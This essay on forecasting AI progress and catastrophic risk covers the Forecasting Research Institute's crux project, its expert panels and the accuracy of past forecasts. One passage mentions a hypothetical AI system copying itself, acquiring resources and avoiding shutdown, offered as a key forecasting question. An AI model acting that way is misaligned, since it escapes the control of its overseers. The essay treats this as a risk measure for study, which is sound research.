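The tournament may have spread people too thinly over too many questions, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a second project on AI alone, with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were very worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. All the worried participants were domain experts, whom the organisers found through effective altruism contacts and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. As the organisers intended, the two groups represent the far ends of the debate.

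In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worriers' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates credited events outside the project, namely the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

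The project's main product was a list of "cruxes", questions that would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. A crux has to satisfy a simple equation:

forecast today = P(crux) × forecast if it happens + (1 − P(crux)) × forecast if it doesn't

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worrier whose forecast is 25 per cent and who finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of a yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2 per cent and a no would raise it to 29.7 per cent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. In their example for a sceptic, the forecast starts at 1 per cent and changes to 3.37 per cent after a yes or 0.41 per cent after a no. Large changes require unlikely answers, because a worrier who thought the reassuring answer was probable would already be less worried.

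The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worriers said they would be somewhat less concerned if years of progress passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

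Most of the other cruxes were informative for only one side. The worriers' best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Many topics common in public debate, including the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, were poor cruxes for both. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable, since trusted colleagues may have learned something, but a group's views can go unchanged for a long time if its members all wait for each other.

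The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the organisers changed the question. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance across almost the whole economy by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worriers put it at 40 per cent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The two sides disagreed mainly about how quickly change would come. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

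The disagreement reflects different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worriers from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a forecast that can be scored, which is probably why eight weeks of careful work on forecasts did not change them.

### Asking again every month

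The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does not try to persuade anyone. It asks the same people some questions more than once, so it can show whether events change their minds. According to the institute's report on the April–May 2026 wave, events do change their minds slightly. Panel members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

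Superforecasters used to be the more cautious group, but they now expect AI to reach some milestones sooner than experts do. The 2026 panel forecast when AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also expect artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than experts, in 2047 rather than 2050.

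The panel's forecasts of task length seem inconsistent. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete at this success rate took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies that the length doubles roughly every seven months. Reaching eight hours would take only one and a quarter more doublings, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. The doubling time would have to rise to about two and a half years or more almost at once. The median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. The first question also asked for a number of hours and the second for a date, and this change of format has shifted AI forecasts before. But nothing in the procedure prompted anyone to compare the two answers. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

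The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
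| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel's conditional forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2100 to a fifth. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that what to expect in worlds where something happens may differ from what that thing causes. If the Democrats win an election because the economy is bad, a bad economy will tend to follow their victories even though they didn't cause it. Rapid AI progress could likewise go together with weak regulation or an arms race, either of which would raise the risk by itself. A policymaker needs to know what slowing AI down would cause, and the panel's question doesn't separate that from correlation.

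Precisely worded questions can exclude events that matter to readers. The same wave asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. The strict rule makes scoring possible, but a reader who wants to know whether governments will intervene in AI would probably count the suspension as an intervention.

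Delphi studies of AI usually cover narrower ground. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review by Alon and colleagues of 13 Delphi studies between 2014 and 2024 on the future of AI in areas such as health care and manufacturing. It also mentions a newer variant, Real-Time AI Delphi, in which language models help build consensus so that the study takes less time and fewer experts drop out. Because groups of models tend to agree too much, organisers who use this variant should keep the experts' unaided first estimates.

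The estimates in the Delphi study of AI risk by Saeri and colleagues cover only five years, but they may be impossible to score even after that. They assume that companies and governments take no further measures, and both have already taken some. If no catastrophe occurs, the experts can say that the measures worked.

### How the forecasts fared

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The clearest misses were on AI. The table below shows the probability each of the two groups had given to the result that occurred.

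| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two crude formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant and seemed slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

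The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected renewable hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

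AI continued to surprise people after the tournament. According to Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated its progress even more than AI experts did. Forecasts about mathematics show how common the mistake was. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. Experts on the institute's monthly panel expected faster progress. Murphy and colleagues, who run the panel, report that its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5 per cent. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that settled one of the seven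 problems.

Todd, a member of the panel, had been more bullish than most and still gave only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He chose which forecasts to review, so his overall conclusion depends partly on his selection. But the tournament's organisers had picked their questions years before anyone knew the answers, and the errors on AI were in the same direction.

In another case, most biosecurity experts in a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute had not expected AI to pass a particular test of virology skills until 2030 or later. AI passed it in early 2025.

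Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Forecasters were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and about 13 points too low on a computer-use benchmark. So people can forecast a year ahead fairly well when they start from current scores, though here too the larger misses were underestimates.

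Other forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they described, or about 75 per cent once they added data up to July 2026. The scenario came from a small team whose members shared a strong view, which is nearly the opposite of a structured panel, but it was closer to the truth on the pace of AI than most panels were. One success doesn't make this a good method, since small teams with strong views have also predicted many things that never happened.

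### Why the procedure didn't help

The rules of a structured panel reduce errors caused by deference, shyness and haste. They don't remove an error that nearly everyone on the panel shares, and neither does averaging the answers, as in the earlier example of 20 experts estimating when a milestone would be reached.

Feedback can even make panellists more comfortable with a shared error. Suppose the median first estimate for a benchmark score is 30 per cent and one panellist has privately estimated 70. After seeing that they are far outside the group and reading 20 explanations for lower numbers, they move to 50. If the true score turns out to be 94, feedback has made the panel's best forecast less accurate. The same move would have improved the forecast if the median had been closer to the true score, as is more often the case.

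The tournament's rewards for distant questions had a similar weakness, because a participant who expected most people to underestimate AI had to predict that underestimate to earn the money.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes, and both probably apply to many others. First, AI progress sped up around 2024, and people didn't know whether to project the old trend or the new one, so they chose something in between. Second, he had not fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. Early on they tend to multiply, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. If a score goes from 8 to 10 per cent and a forecaster adds 2 points for each of the next three periods, the forecast is 16 per cent. If the score doubles each time, it reaches 80.

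Superforecasters may have suffered most because of habits that work well on other topics. Predicting little change is sensible on most questions, as the performance of the no-change formula showed. Someone who has learned this from hundreds of questions about elections and wars will apply it to AI, and will be wrong for as long as AI keeps advancing quickly.

Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but, like those humans, have underestimated AI progress. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". If people, markets and machines learn to forecast from the same history, adding more of them to a panel protects less against error than their number suggests.

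Finding out soon that you were wrong does seem to help. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and that his later forecasts were more accurate. The monthly panel also raised its expectations between 2025 and 2026, though not by enough to keep up. A single workshop, however well run, doesn't give participants this feedback.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The near-term results don't settle the argument about extinction. The experts predicted AI progress more accurately and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, which may give officials some reason to believe them.

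In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the quarter of participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions held much the same views about long-term risk as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of every kind of long-run risk were close to zero. There may be no relationship, or 38 questions, only some of them about AI, may be too few to reveal one. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

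Fast progress gives some support to the more worried forecasters, because it means the danger could arise sooner. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that this support is limited. When the organisers asked them to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent, still a third of the experts' original 3 per cent. In the eight-week project, too, both sides expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what it would do. A forecaster can be wrong about mathematics benchmarks and still be right that AI won't kill everyone, or the reverse.

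Waiting for the outcome won't help much either, because survival would barely change the odds of which group had judged the risk better, and extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Suppose you give the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent an even chance of being correct. If AI hasn't destroyed humanity by 2100, the probability that the experts were right falls from 50 per cent to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.9962), or 49.3 per cent.

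Some researchers conclude that a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes much more from ignorance than from chance. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single number would hide how little you know. Mathematicians call these lower and upper bounds belief and plausibility, and have rigorous ways of working with them.

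A panel could ask each member for the lowest risk the evidence supports and the highest it can't rule out. A sceptic might answer zero and 5 per cent, and a worrier 2 and 60. Those ranges overlap, which isn't apparent from the eight-week project's medians of 0.12 and 20 per cent. But a minister who asked how likely a catastrophe is would get a range too wide to use in a cost-benefit calculation.
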